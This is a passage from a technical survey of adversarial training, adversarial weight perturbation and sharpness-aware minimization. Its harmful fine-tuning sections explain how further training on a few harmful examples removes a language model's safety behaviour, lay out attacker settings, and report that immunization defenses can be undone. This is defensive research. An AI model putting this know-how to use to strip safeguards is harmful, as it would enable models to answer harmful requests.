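# Adversarial weight perturbation, sharpness, and perturbation-aware alignment against harmful fine-tuning

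## Perturbing inputs, perturbing weights, and fine-tuning away a model's safety

A neural network computes its answer from an input, such as an image or a sentence, and from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Small changes to either can make the answer wrong. Since about 2014, researchers have trained networks to withstand the most damaging small changes they can find. They began with changes to the input and by 2020 had extended the idea to the weights, a technique called adversarial weight perturbation. In 2024, researchers applied the idea to large language models, where further training on a few harmful examples can undo the safety behavior that a developer has trained in.

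Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the desired one. The gradient of the loss with respect to some quantity is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each entry of that quantity. Ordinary training computes the gradient with respect to the weights and moves the weights slightly against it, many thousands of times. One can also hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and move the input along it to increase the loss. This produces an adversarial example, an input that looks unchanged to a person but that the network gets wrong.

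Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to small input changes adding up. Much of a network's computation is summing weighted inputs. If each of n inputs shifts by ε in the direction that increases the sum, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum increases by εmn. With a thousand inputs, weights of about 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the sum increases by about 1, although each input changes by only 0.01. A shift the size of the last bit of an 8-bit pixel was enough to change how GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labeled a photograph.

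The same paper reports the effect of training on such inputs. On handwritten digits, it cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial examples, depending on the kind of noise.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

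minimize over θ the average of ( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with correct label y, and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network on the inputs the attack finds. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so every method approximates it. Mądry and colleagues took many small gradient steps and pulled the input back into S after each. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks were still more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. The approximation that needs the least compute takes a single step, and most methods that perturb weights or hidden activations use it.

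### The worst-case step

Let u stand for whatever one chooses to perturb. It may be the input, the weights, or an embedding, meaning the vector of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to u, with everything else fixed. For a small change d,

L(u + d) ≈ L(u) + g·d

The dot product g·d is the length of g times the length of d times the cosine of the angle between them. Among all changes of length at most ρ, it is therefore largest when d uses the full length and points along g:

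d = ρg/‖g‖, which raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖

A step of the same length in the opposite direction lowers the loss by about the same amount. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, derived the loss-raising step for weights, and Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, derived it for the embeddings of a language model. If the bound applies to the largest absolute entry of d instead of its length, as in the 2014 experiments, the same argument gives a step whose entries all have the same size, each with the sign of its slope.

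A loss with two weights shows how good the approximation is. At the point (1, 1), the loss L = ½(4w₁² + w₂²) is 2.5 and its gradient g is (4, 1), with length √17 ≈ 4.123. For ρ = 0.1 the predicted rise is 0.412. The step leads to about (1.097, 1.024), where the loss is 2.931, so the actual rise is 0.431. The difference of 0.019 comes from curvature, which makes the slope steeper along the step. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) expands the rise as ρ‖g‖ plus ½ρ² times the curvature in the direction of the gradient, with an error of order ρ³. Here that curvature is 65/17, or about 3.82, and ½ × 0.01 × 3.82 ≈ 0.019. Because of this curvature, a step of the same length in the opposite direction lowers the loss by only 0.393.

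The best possible step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.4315, barely more than the 0.4314 from the gradient step. A step of the same length in a random direction raises it by 0.0125 on average, entirely because of curvature, since the slopes cancel out when averaged over all directions. To first order, a random step in n dimensions typically changes the loss by 1/√n as much as the worst-case step does, so the contrast grows with the number of dimensions. For a model with seven billion weights, the fraction is about 1/84,000. This is also roughly why training on noise helped the digit classifiers so little.

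The approximation needs some care near the end of training, when the weights are close to a minimum and the average gradient over the training set, and therefore the term ρ‖g‖, is nearly zero. Single examples still have nonzero gradients. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) gives a small example in which the training set contains the same input three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best a classifier can do is give label 1 a probability of 2/3. At that point, the slopes of the three losses with respect to the difference between the two class scores are −1/3, −1/3 and +2/3, which sum to zero.

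The effect is also large in trained networks. When Opazo shifted the last hidden embedding of five CIFAR-10 classifiers by 0.1% of its length, the first-order term was a median of 10.6 times as large as a standard estimate of the curvature term. An attacker who can choose a separate change for each example therefore keeps a first-order advantage, which is mostly gone for an attacker who must change the shared weights, at least on the loss that training has already minimized.

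### Where the two kinds of perturbation meet

Most of a network's weights sit in linear layers, which multiply an incoming vector x by a matrix W. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) compares perturbing the input with perturbing the weights at such a layer. Both add a shift to the original output Wx, since changing the input by δ gives W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ and changing the weights by Δ gives (W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx.

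For a single example, a weight change can produce any shift at all. To move the output embedding by e, set

Δ = exᵀ/‖x‖²

Then Δx = e(xᵀx)/‖x‖² = e. The size of this Δ is ‖e‖/‖x‖, and no smaller matrix maps x to e. For example, if x = (3, 4) and e = (1, 0), Δ has top row (0.12, 0.16) and zeros below, so the first entry of Δx is 0.12 × 3 + 0.16 × 4 = 1. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general form of this identity to connect robustness in embedding space with flatness in weight space.

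But a weight change applies to every example. The Δ above moves any other input x′ by e(x·x′)/‖x‖². The input (4, 3) moves by 0.96 of e, while (4, −3), which is at a right angle to x, does not move. Moving two similar examples in different directions requires a large weight change. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019), in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, considered a matrix that moves two points a distance ε apart by one unit each, in perpendicular directions. Its norm must be at least √2/ε, which is 141 for ε = 0.01.

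For a comparable budget, perturbing weights is a weaker attack than perturbing inputs or embeddings, because one weight change has to do damage across a whole batch, while inputs or embeddings can be perturbed differently for each example. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) treats this as a defect of training with one weight perturbation per batch, and reweights the examples to approximate a separate perturbation for each.

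The converse matters more for a defender. Any change Δ to the layer's weights shifts the downstream embedding by at most ‖Δ‖‖x‖. If the loss stays low under every embedding shift of length up to ρ, it also stays low under every change to that layer's weights of size up to ρ/‖x‖. Vaccine, a defense for language models, relies on this link. Because fine-tuning shifts embeddings by altering weights, Vaccine trains the model against shifted embeddings.

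The argument has two weak points. First, a bound of fixed length means less when the embeddings are long. Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen this problem in 2014, when they perturbed hidden layers with unbounded activations and training reduced the perturbations' effect by making the activations very large. Second, fine-tuning changes many layers at once, with nonlinear operations between them, and a change in an early layer alters the x that every later layer receives.

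### Sharpness

Sharpness is how much the loss can rise when the weights move by at most a given distance. In the notation of Foret and colleagues, it is

( max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ) − L(w)

and a flat region is one where this number is small. Their training method, sharpness-aware minimization or SAM, looks for weights whose whole neighborhood has low loss. In the two-weight example the sharpness at (1, 1) is 0.4315 for ρ = 0.1. At the minimum, (0, 0), the gradient is zero and the worst-case formula gives no direction, but the sharpness is still ½ × 4 × 0.01 = 0.02. All of that is curvature.

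Measured sharpness depends on how the network is parameterized. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w₁w₂ and has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function and both have zero loss, yet the largest curvature is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Many real networks allow the same rescaling between layers. Adaptive sharpness, which *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) restates, avoids the problem by measuring the perturbation relative to the weights. A claim that one model is flatter than another is therefore hard to interpret unless the sharpness measure is given.

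Flat weights also guarantee less about altered inputs than the linear-layer identity might suggest. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025) argue that flatness gives robustness only near the points where it is measured. They found that adversarial examples often end up in wide, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. Opazo showed that the proof of even the local guarantee needed repair because it drops the first-order term for single examples, and built a case where the loss rises by more than 210 times what the published bound allows.

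### Harmful fine-tuning

The provider of a language model usually gives it safety training, called the alignment stage, before anyone else fine-tunes it. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example answers, including safe answers to harmful prompts. The alignment loss is the loss on these prompt-answer pairs. The harmful loss is the loss on the same kind of prompts paired with harmful answers, and it should stay high. Harmful fine-tuning is further training on data that contains harmful examples. This lowers the harmful loss, and the model starts to comply with harmful prompts.

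The worst-case step partly explains why fine-tuning removes safety so easily. After the alignment stage, the alignment loss is near a minimum and its average gradient is small. Nothing has flattened the harmful loss, so a training step of length ρ along its negative gradient lowers it by about ρ‖g‖, where g is now the gradient of the harmful loss. The next step does the same from the new weights. A defense that secures good behavior within a distance ρ of the released weights protects the model only while fine-tuning stays within that distance, and an attacker has no reason to keep it there.

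What the attacker can do depends on the setting. In the first, a company offers fine-tuning as a service. Users upload data, and the company trains the model and runs it on its own servers. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu et al., 2024) describes the standard version of this threat. The user controls the data, of which a share p is harmful, and the provider controls alignment, fine-tuning and deployment. The user may be malicious or may simply have failed to clean a dataset, and even harmless data can make the model somewhat less safe. Repeating the whole alignment stage after every request would cost too much and could undo the customization the user paid for. These problems favor a defense built into the alignment stage, which the provider runs only once.

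In the second setting, the attacker has the weights, through an open release or theft. The attacker now chooses the data, loss function, optimizer, learning rate and number of steps, and can modify the architecture. The developer can act only before the weights are released or stolen. Money still limits the attacker, who is usually assumed to be able to afford fine-tuning but not training a comparable model from scratch.

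Many experiments and attackers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of full-parameter fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W and trains an addition BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. At rank 8, the setting in the Vaccine experiments, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. Still, the rank-1 matrix exᵀ/‖x‖² is enough to move one embedding anywhere, and a change of rank 8 can move eight linearly independent embeddings anywhere at the same time.

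Two measurements recur in this literature. Fine-tune accuracy is the accuracy on the user's legitimate task after fine-tuning. The harmful score, or attack success rate, is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a judge marks as harmful. In the Vaccine experiments, the judge was a moderation model and the prompts were 500 unseen instructions from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions. Other papers use other judges, so harmful scores are not directly comparable across papers.

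The baseline results from those experiments show that the attack can be hard to detect. Huang, Hu and Liu gave Llama2-7B ordinary SFT alignment and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly from a sentiment classification task. The harmful score was 48.6% when none of the examples were harmful, 55.2% when 10% were, and 60.0% when 20% were. Fine-tune accuracy stayed between 94.2% and 94.8%, so a provider that checked only the customer's task would have seen nothing wrong. However, the baseline was not very safe before the attack, and the experiment understates what the attack could do to a well-defended model.

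### Four conditions for a defense

Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, set out what a successful defense would have to achieve, mainly with released weights in mind. The defender first chooses a harmfulness measure and the highest level that is acceptable. An immunized model then has to meet these conditions:

- **Resistance.** Under strong resistance, harmful training never pushes the model past the acceptable level, however long it runs. Under weak resistance it does so eventually, but only after so many steps that the attack exceeds the attacker's budget.
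- **Stability.** On harmless tasks the immunized model performs about as well as the original.
- **Generalization.** Resistance extends to harmful data that the defender did not have, either from the same domain or, which is harder, from a different one.
- **Trainability.** The model still learns harmless tasks in about as many steps as before. This condition is optional, since a model that nobody can fine-tune is also safe from harmful fine-tuning, but users would then have a reason to undo the defense.

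The harmful score after an attack measures resistance. By the definitions above, fine-tune accuracy is closer to a measure of trainability, because it describes the model after the user's training. The survey by Huang and colleagues instead classifies it as a measure of stability, but a defense could score well on fine-tune accuracy and still have damaged the model's general abilities before fine-tuning.

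Weak resistance is the more realistic target so far. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests its defense, BECON, on harmful score, general benchmarks and the ability to learn harmless tasks, which covers most of the list. It concludes that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and that stronger resistance lowers overall performance.

Results of this kind depend heavily on the attack. Rosati and colleagues therefore ask researchers to test learning rates from too low for any learning to high enough to wreck the model, to train on as much harmful data as they can, and to design attacks that exploit knowledge of the defense. Their framework covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning attacks. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four immunization methods, mostly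 for image models, against supervised fine-tuning, changing either the harmful data, the attacker's fine-tuning method, or the starting weights while keeping the rest fixed. Each change substantially weakened the protection, and in many cases the immunized model relearned the harmful capability nearly as well as an unprotected one.

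## Adversarial weight perturbation in image classifiers

A network trained on adversarial examples resists attacks on its training images much better than attacks on new ones. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) measured this difference on PreAct ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on attacked CIFAR-10 images for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The attack could change each color value by at most 8 of 255 levels. At the end of training, the network classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. This 41-point difference is the robust generalization gap. Training on unaltered images leaves a gap of less than 10 points.

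Most of the gap opens late in training. Robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) peaked on the test set at epoch 103, shortly after the first learning rate cut, then fell while it kept rising on the training set. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) reports the same pattern, with the loss on attacked test images climbing to about 4. Giving all ten classes equal probability yields a loss of only 2.3, so their network was confidently wrong on many images. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which uses the network saved near the peak. Wu, Xia and Wang wanted a method that could also use the rest of training.

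### Plotting the loss around the trained weights

A weight loss landscape plot shows how the loss changes as the weights move away from their trained values. Wu, Xia and Wang drew a random direction d and rescaled it so that each block of weights in d was as long as the matching block in the network. They then plotted

g(α) = average over images of ( max over allowed x′ of L(w + αd, x′, y) )

for a range of α. If the curve stays low on both sides of α = 0, the landscape is flat in that direction.

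Earlier plots calculated the inner maximum incorrectly. Each α gives a slightly different network, and the most damaging input usually differs from one network to the next. Prabhu et al. and Yu et al. generated adversarial examples once, against the trained network, and reused them along the whole curve. Those examples have their full effect at α = 0 but are generally too weak elsewhere, so the curve is too low away from the center and looks too flat. Neither group found the expected link between flatness and the gap.

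A linear classifier with two inputs illustrates the error. Its score for the correct class is w·x with w = (1, 0.2), and the attacker can shift each input by up to ε. The best attack lowers both inputs by ε, which reduces the score by 1.2ε. If the weights change to (1, −0.2), the same attack reduces the score by only 0.8ε, but lowering the first input and raising the second still reduces it by 1.2ε.

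Wu, Xia and Wang therefore ran a new attack at every α, and now the sharpness in the plots matched changes in the gap. The landscape stayed flat until the peak at epoch 103 and became sharper as the gap widened. With a different learning rate schedule, both changes began only after about epoch 175. The pattern also held for two other architectures, two other datasets and another type of attack bound. Early stopping and three published variants of adversarial training all gave flatter landscapes and smaller gaps than the plain method, although none of them is designed to flatten the landscape directly.

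### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) does aim at flatness. It adds a second maximization to adversarial training:

minimize over w ( max over v of the average over images of ( max over x′ of L(w + v, x′, y) ) )

Each image has its own x′, but all images in a batch share the weight perturbation v. In every layer l, v must satisfy ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖w_l‖, and the main experiments use γ = 0.005. With the default settings, one training step goes as follows:

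1. Start each image at a random point within the allowed bound and take ten gradient steps that raise the loss, leaving the weights alone. This gives x′.
2. Hold x′ fixed and take one worst-case step in the weights. In each layer, v_l points along the gradient of the batch's average loss and has length γ‖w_l‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at w + v, on the same attacked images.
4. Remove v and apply this gradient to the original weights: w ← w − η∇L(w + v), where η is the learning rate.

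The last step returns to w so that the uphill moves don't accumulate. In the two-weight loss ½(4w₁² + w₂²) used earlier, a worst-case step of length 0.1 from (1, 1) changes the gradient from (4, 1) to about (4.39, 1.02), so the update pushes about 10% harder along the steep axis and 2% harder along the shallow one. In a network, where curvature varies, the extra push steers training away from steep regions.

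AWP adds little to the computation that adversarial training already requires. With a ten-step attack, each training step takes eleven gradient computations, ten for the attack and one for the update. AWP adds one more, which should increase the total by about 9%, and Wu, Xia and Wang measured roughly 8%. Taking five or ten steps in the weights instead of one made almost no difference to robust accuracy.

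The bound is relative to the weights because of scale invariance, which the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² illustrated earlier. A fixed bound would affect two rescaled versions of the same network differently. Adding 0.1 to the second weight raises that loss to 0.01 at (1, 1) but to 1 at (10, 0.1), whereas increasing each weight by 10% raises it to 0.044 at both points. Stutz and colleagues saw the same problem in a trained classifier, where rescaling the weights changed the largest curvature from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without changing robustness.

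### What AWP gained

Wu, Xia and Wang added AWP to five training methods and tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. Among these methods, TRADES penalizes differences between a network's outputs on an image and on its attacked version, MART gives more weight to misclassified images, and RST adds unlabeled images with labels predicted by an earlier network. All figures are for larger networks, called WideResNets, on CIFAR-10.

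| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Clean, with AWP (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | AutoAttack, with AWP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07 | 85.57 | 52.60 | 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 | 85.36 | 53.08 | 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 | 84.43 | 51.10 | 54.23 |
| Pre-training on other images | 87.89 | 88.33 | 54.92 | 57.39 |
| RST | 89.69 | 88.25 | 59.53 | 60.05 |

AWP improved every method's robustness to AutoAttack, but it improved RST's by only half a point and lowered RST's clean accuracy by 1.4 points. RST trains on additional data, which narrows the generalization gap by itself, so AWP probably had less of the gap left to close. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, extra unlabeled images reduced the gap from 52 points to under 6.

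The table compares each method at its best checkpoint, but AWP has a much larger effect at the end of training. For PreAct ResNet-18, plain adversarial training reached 52.79% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack at its best checkpoint and 44.44% at the last epoch. With AWP, the figures were 55.39% and 54.73%. AWP therefore gained 10.3 points at the last epoch but only 2.6 at the best checkpoint, so most of its benefit comes from preventing the late decline, which early stopping also avoids. AWP also lowered clean accuracy at the best checkpoint from 85.57% to 82.00%.

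Random weight perturbations were a poor substitute for adversarial ones. They flattened the landscape only when they were at least 60% as large as the weights, and at 100% they made it about as flat as AWP did at 0.5%. Random perturbations of up to 30% left robust accuracy on the test set almost unchanged. From 60% upward, robust accuracy fell because the network could no longer learn to resist attacks even on its training images.

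### When flatness helps

Flatness alone does not determine robust accuracy on the test set, which equals robust accuracy on the training set minus the gap between the two. Flatness affects the gap, but a network that has learned little can also have almost no gap. Of the methods Wu, Xia and Wang compared, early stopping gave the flattest landscape and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust accuracy on the test set. It ended training at around epoch 100, when robust accuracy on the training set was only about 60%, more than 20 points below the value it reached with full training.

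AWP has the same limit. With γ = 0.02, it produced its flattest landscape and smallest gap, but robust accuracy fell on both the training and test sets. Wu, Xia and Wang conclude that flatness improves test robustness only if training robustness is already high. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) repeats this condition when it uses the same kind of plot to explain a different training method.

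These plots only show random directions, and people judge them by eye. Stutz and colleagues replaced them with two measurements of how much the loss on attacked images rises when the weights change. One is the average rise over ten random perturbations, each half as large as the weights. The other is the largest rise they could find with perturbations of at most 0.075% of the weights. They ran AutoAttack on 1,000 test images and reported the robust error, the share of attacked images that the network gets wrong:

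| Method | Robust error, last epoch (%) | Robust error, early stopping (%) | Average rise in loss | Largest rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 62.8 | 54.6 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| AWP | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Weight averaging | 60.0 | 53.0 | 1.28 | 5.98 |
| Automatic image augmentation | 54.0 | 53.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Random errors added to labels | 56.2 | 55.5 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
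| Extra unlabeled images | 48.9 | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

AWP is designed to reduce the worst-case rise, and it does, but augmentation and label noise reduce it much further without computing any weight perturbation. With early stopping, AWP's lead over plain adversarial training shrinks to one point, or ten images out of 1,000. Weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights from earlier steps, does slightly better. These differences are within sampling error.

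Across all their models, the loss on attacked test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average rise but 0.54 with the worst-case rise, although Wu, Xia and Wang had argued that the worst case is what matters. Stutz and colleagues caution that the worst-case measurement depends strongly on the chosen perturbation size, which makes it less suitable for comparing methods. In plots along worst-case directions, the AWP network even looked particularly sharp.

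Flatness also depends on which attack defines the loss. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) examines adversarial training with a single-step attack, which takes little compute but can abruptly produce networks that fail against stronger attacks. It finds that the training loss is nearly flat along the direction from the robust weights to the failed ones. A landscape plot made with the single-step attack would therefore not show the failure, much as the early plots with reused examples understated sharpness.

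### The PAC-Bayes argument

Wu, Xia and Wang also give a theoretical reason why AWP should work. They take it from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected test error of a network with random noise u added to its weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training examples,

expected test error at w + u ≤ ρ(w) + ( E[ρ(w + u)] − ρ(w) ) + 4√( (KL + ln(2n/δ)) / n )

Here ρ is the error rate on attacked training images and E is the average over the noise. KL measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from a reference distribution, the prior. The middle term is the average rise in error under noise. The last term grows as the weights become larger relative to the noise. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) concludes from this kind of bound that sharpness alone does not ensure generalization and has to be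 combined with the size of the weights.

Wu, Xia and Wang add Gaussian noise with standard deviation α‖w‖ to each weight to keep the last term constant. They then replace the average over the noise with the maximum, which is at least as large. AWP minimizes a maximum of this kind, so they conclude that AWP controls the bound.

The replacement is valid only if the maximum is taken over a region containing essentially all the noise, but AWP searches only a small ball of radius γ‖w‖ around w. With k weights, the noise has a length close to α‖w‖√k, so it fits inside the ball only if α is no larger than about γ/√k. For a prior centered at zero with the same spread, KL is 1/(2α²), which is then at least k/(2γ²). With γ = 0.005, 50,000 training images and 11 million weights, about the size of a ResNet-18, the last term is roughly 8,400. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative.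 To bring the last term below 1, the noise would have to be more than 40 times as long as the weight vector, far outside the ball that AWP searches.

The argument makes two further assumptions. The first is that noise does not reduce the test error, since the bound applies to the noisy network and carries over to the network itself only under that condition. Foret and colleagues state this condition explicitly in their similar theorem for SAM. The second is that the prior is fixed before training, but here its spread depends on the trained weights. Foret and colleagues solve this problem by proving the bound for a series of priors at once.

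Even a valid bound would not explain the main experimental result. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that moving from the average to the maximum only loosens the bound, so in theory random noise should do better than worst-case perturbation. They compared three kinds of weight perturbation in ordinary, non-adversarial training: random, worst-case for the whole training set, and worst-case for groups of 128 examples. Only the last improved test accuracy substantially, even though its bound is the loosest.

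Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, analyze worst-case weight perturbations. For example, if every weight in the last layer changes by at most ε, the difference between two class scores changes by at most 2ε times the sum of the layer's inputs. Their guarantees do not cover AWP, because they perturb the weights on unaltered images, while AWP computes its weight perturbation on images that have already been adversarially altered.

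Another approach returns to the average loss under random weight noise. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, call AWP's objective "only loosely connected" to the bound and directly minimize another version of it. Their objective adds two penalties to the usual loss on attacked images, one on the size of the weights and one on the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. For small noise, that sum determines how much the loss rises on average.

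Computing this sum for a whole network takes too much computation, so the method penalizes only the last layer, where a simple formula exists. On CIFAR-10 it matched or beat the best alternative tested. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points to 48.9%. Average flatness can therefore be a useful training target. Small random perturbations probably failed because they barely change the loss, leaving training almost nothing to correct.

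### CIFAR-10 robustness since 2020

When Wu, Xia and Wang published their results, AWP ranked first on the AutoAttack leaderboard both with and without additional data. In April 2026 its two entries ranked 33rd and 56th on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard for robust image classifiers, with robust accuracies of 60.04% and 56.17%. The top entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), had 73.71% and was still first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings in June.

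Much of the progress came from data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic ones, using TRADES and weight averaging. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), also used synthetic images and reached 74.97% accuracy against AutoAttack with a different architecture. With that much data, a network is less likely to overfit, which is the problem AWP addressed. AWP is still used where data is scarcer. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), for example, includes it in a study of robust fine-tuning for models that combine images and text.

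Training for robustness still lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 models with normally trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models averaged 87.49% accuracy on clean images, 7.59 points lower than the normally trained networks, and 53.44% under attack.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much data and compute developers use. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like its original label. Reaching that level by scaling current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

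## Sharpness-aware minimization and robustness to altered inputs

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) flattens the loss on images that an attack has already altered. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), published the same year, perturbs the weights similarly but trains on unaltered data. Foret and colleagues designed it to improve accuracy on new data, not to resist attacks. But since changing a linear layer's weights and changing its input both shift its output, SAM might also make a network harder to fool. Experiments since 2023 show that it helps against very small input changes, though researchers disagree about whether flatness is the reason.

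### One SAM step

SAM minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights, plus a penalty on large weights:

minimize over w ( max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ) + λ‖w‖²

Each training step uses one batch of unaltered examples:

1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at w.
2. Take the worst-case step to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient again at this new point, on the same batch.
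4. Return to w and update it with the second gradient.

The exact derivative has another term, because the perturbation changes when w changes. Foret and colleagues dropped this term to save computation. In an initial experiment, keeping it made the results worse, and they did not determine why.

A SAM step needs two gradient computations, compared with twelve for an AWP step that uses a ten-step attack on the images. AWP bounds each layer's perturbation relative to that layer's weights, while SAM uses a single radius ρ for the whole network. For example, if the gradients in a two-layer network have lengths 3 and 4, a radius of 0.05 moves the first layer by 0.03 and the second by 0.04, whatever the size of their weights.

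In the 2020 experiments, SAM cut the ImageNet error rate of ResNet-152, a 152-layer classifier, from 20.3% to 18.4%. On CIFAR-10 with 80% of the training labels randomly changed, a small network reached 77.9% accuracy on clean test images with SAM and 26.2% without it. SAM also flattened the loss as intended, reducing its largest curvature for one CIFAR-10 network from about 24 to 1.0.

When several chips share a batch, each can compute a separate weight perturbation for its own group of examples. Foret and colleagues found that smaller groups tended to give better accuracy. Smaller groups also bring SAM closer to adversarial training, since fewer examples share each perturbation.

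*Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) describes several later variants that change the uphill step or the computation it requires. Multi-step SAM takes more than one uphill step and uses the last gradient, while MSAM averages all the gradients except the one at the starting point. ESAM saves computation by perturbing randomly chosen weights and selecting the examples that matter most for sharpness. Focal-SAM controls sharpness separately for each class.

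### Rescaled weights and adaptive sharpness

One objection to SAM's single radius predates SAM. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the rescaling described earlier works in networks of rectifier units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's output. A network in a sharp minimum can therefore generalize exactly as well as one in a flat minimum.

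Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, addressed this by measuring each weight's change relative to the weight itself. In the simplest version of their adaptive SAM, the perturbation must satisfy

√( Σ (εᵢ/wᵢ)² ) ≤ ρ

and the worst-case step becomes εᵢ = ρwᵢ²gᵢ / √( Σ (wⱼgⱼ)² ), so large weights move more. For the earlier loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the largest curvature measured relative to the weights is 4 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

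Adaptive sharpness also predicted generalization better than ordinary sharpness did in their experiments. They trained networks with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout, and ranked them by sharpness and by generalization gap. The rank correlation was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

That result did not carry over to larger models. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) measured adaptive sharpness in 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet and found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative. Across the paper's experiments, sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate, which can help or hurt generalization. On data that differed from the training data, sharper models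 often did better. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) likewise found both sharp and flat models that generalized perfectly on synthetic tasks.

This is consistent with the accuracy gains from SAM, because a training method can work even if the quantity it reduces is a poor way to rank networks trained by other methods. But this also means that a gain from SAM is weak evidence that flatness caused the gain.

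### A model with one robust feature

Zhang, He and colleagues asked in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* whether SAM alone protects against altered inputs, and why it might. Their explanation, worked out in a small model, is that SAM and adversarial training both make a network rely more on robust features, the properties of an input that a small change cannot reverse.

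The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise, and no small change can flip its sign. The other n features are weak. Each is normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, so one alone predicts y poorly. Their sum predicts y better, because its mean is nηy and its standard deviation is only √n. With n = 100 and η = 0.1, the mean is 10y and the standard deviation is 10, so the sign of the sum gives the right label 84% of the time. However, an attacker who can shift every weak feature by ε can change the mean of the sum from nηy to n(η − ε)y.

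The classifier adds up the features with weights and outputs the sign of the total. By symmetry, the best weights for the weak features are all equal, so one can set them to 1 and ask only how large w₁ should be. The robust-feature weight W is w₁ divided by the sum of the other weights, here w₁/n. Zhang and colleagues derive:

- Standard training: W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)
- Adversarial training: W = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2n(η − ε))
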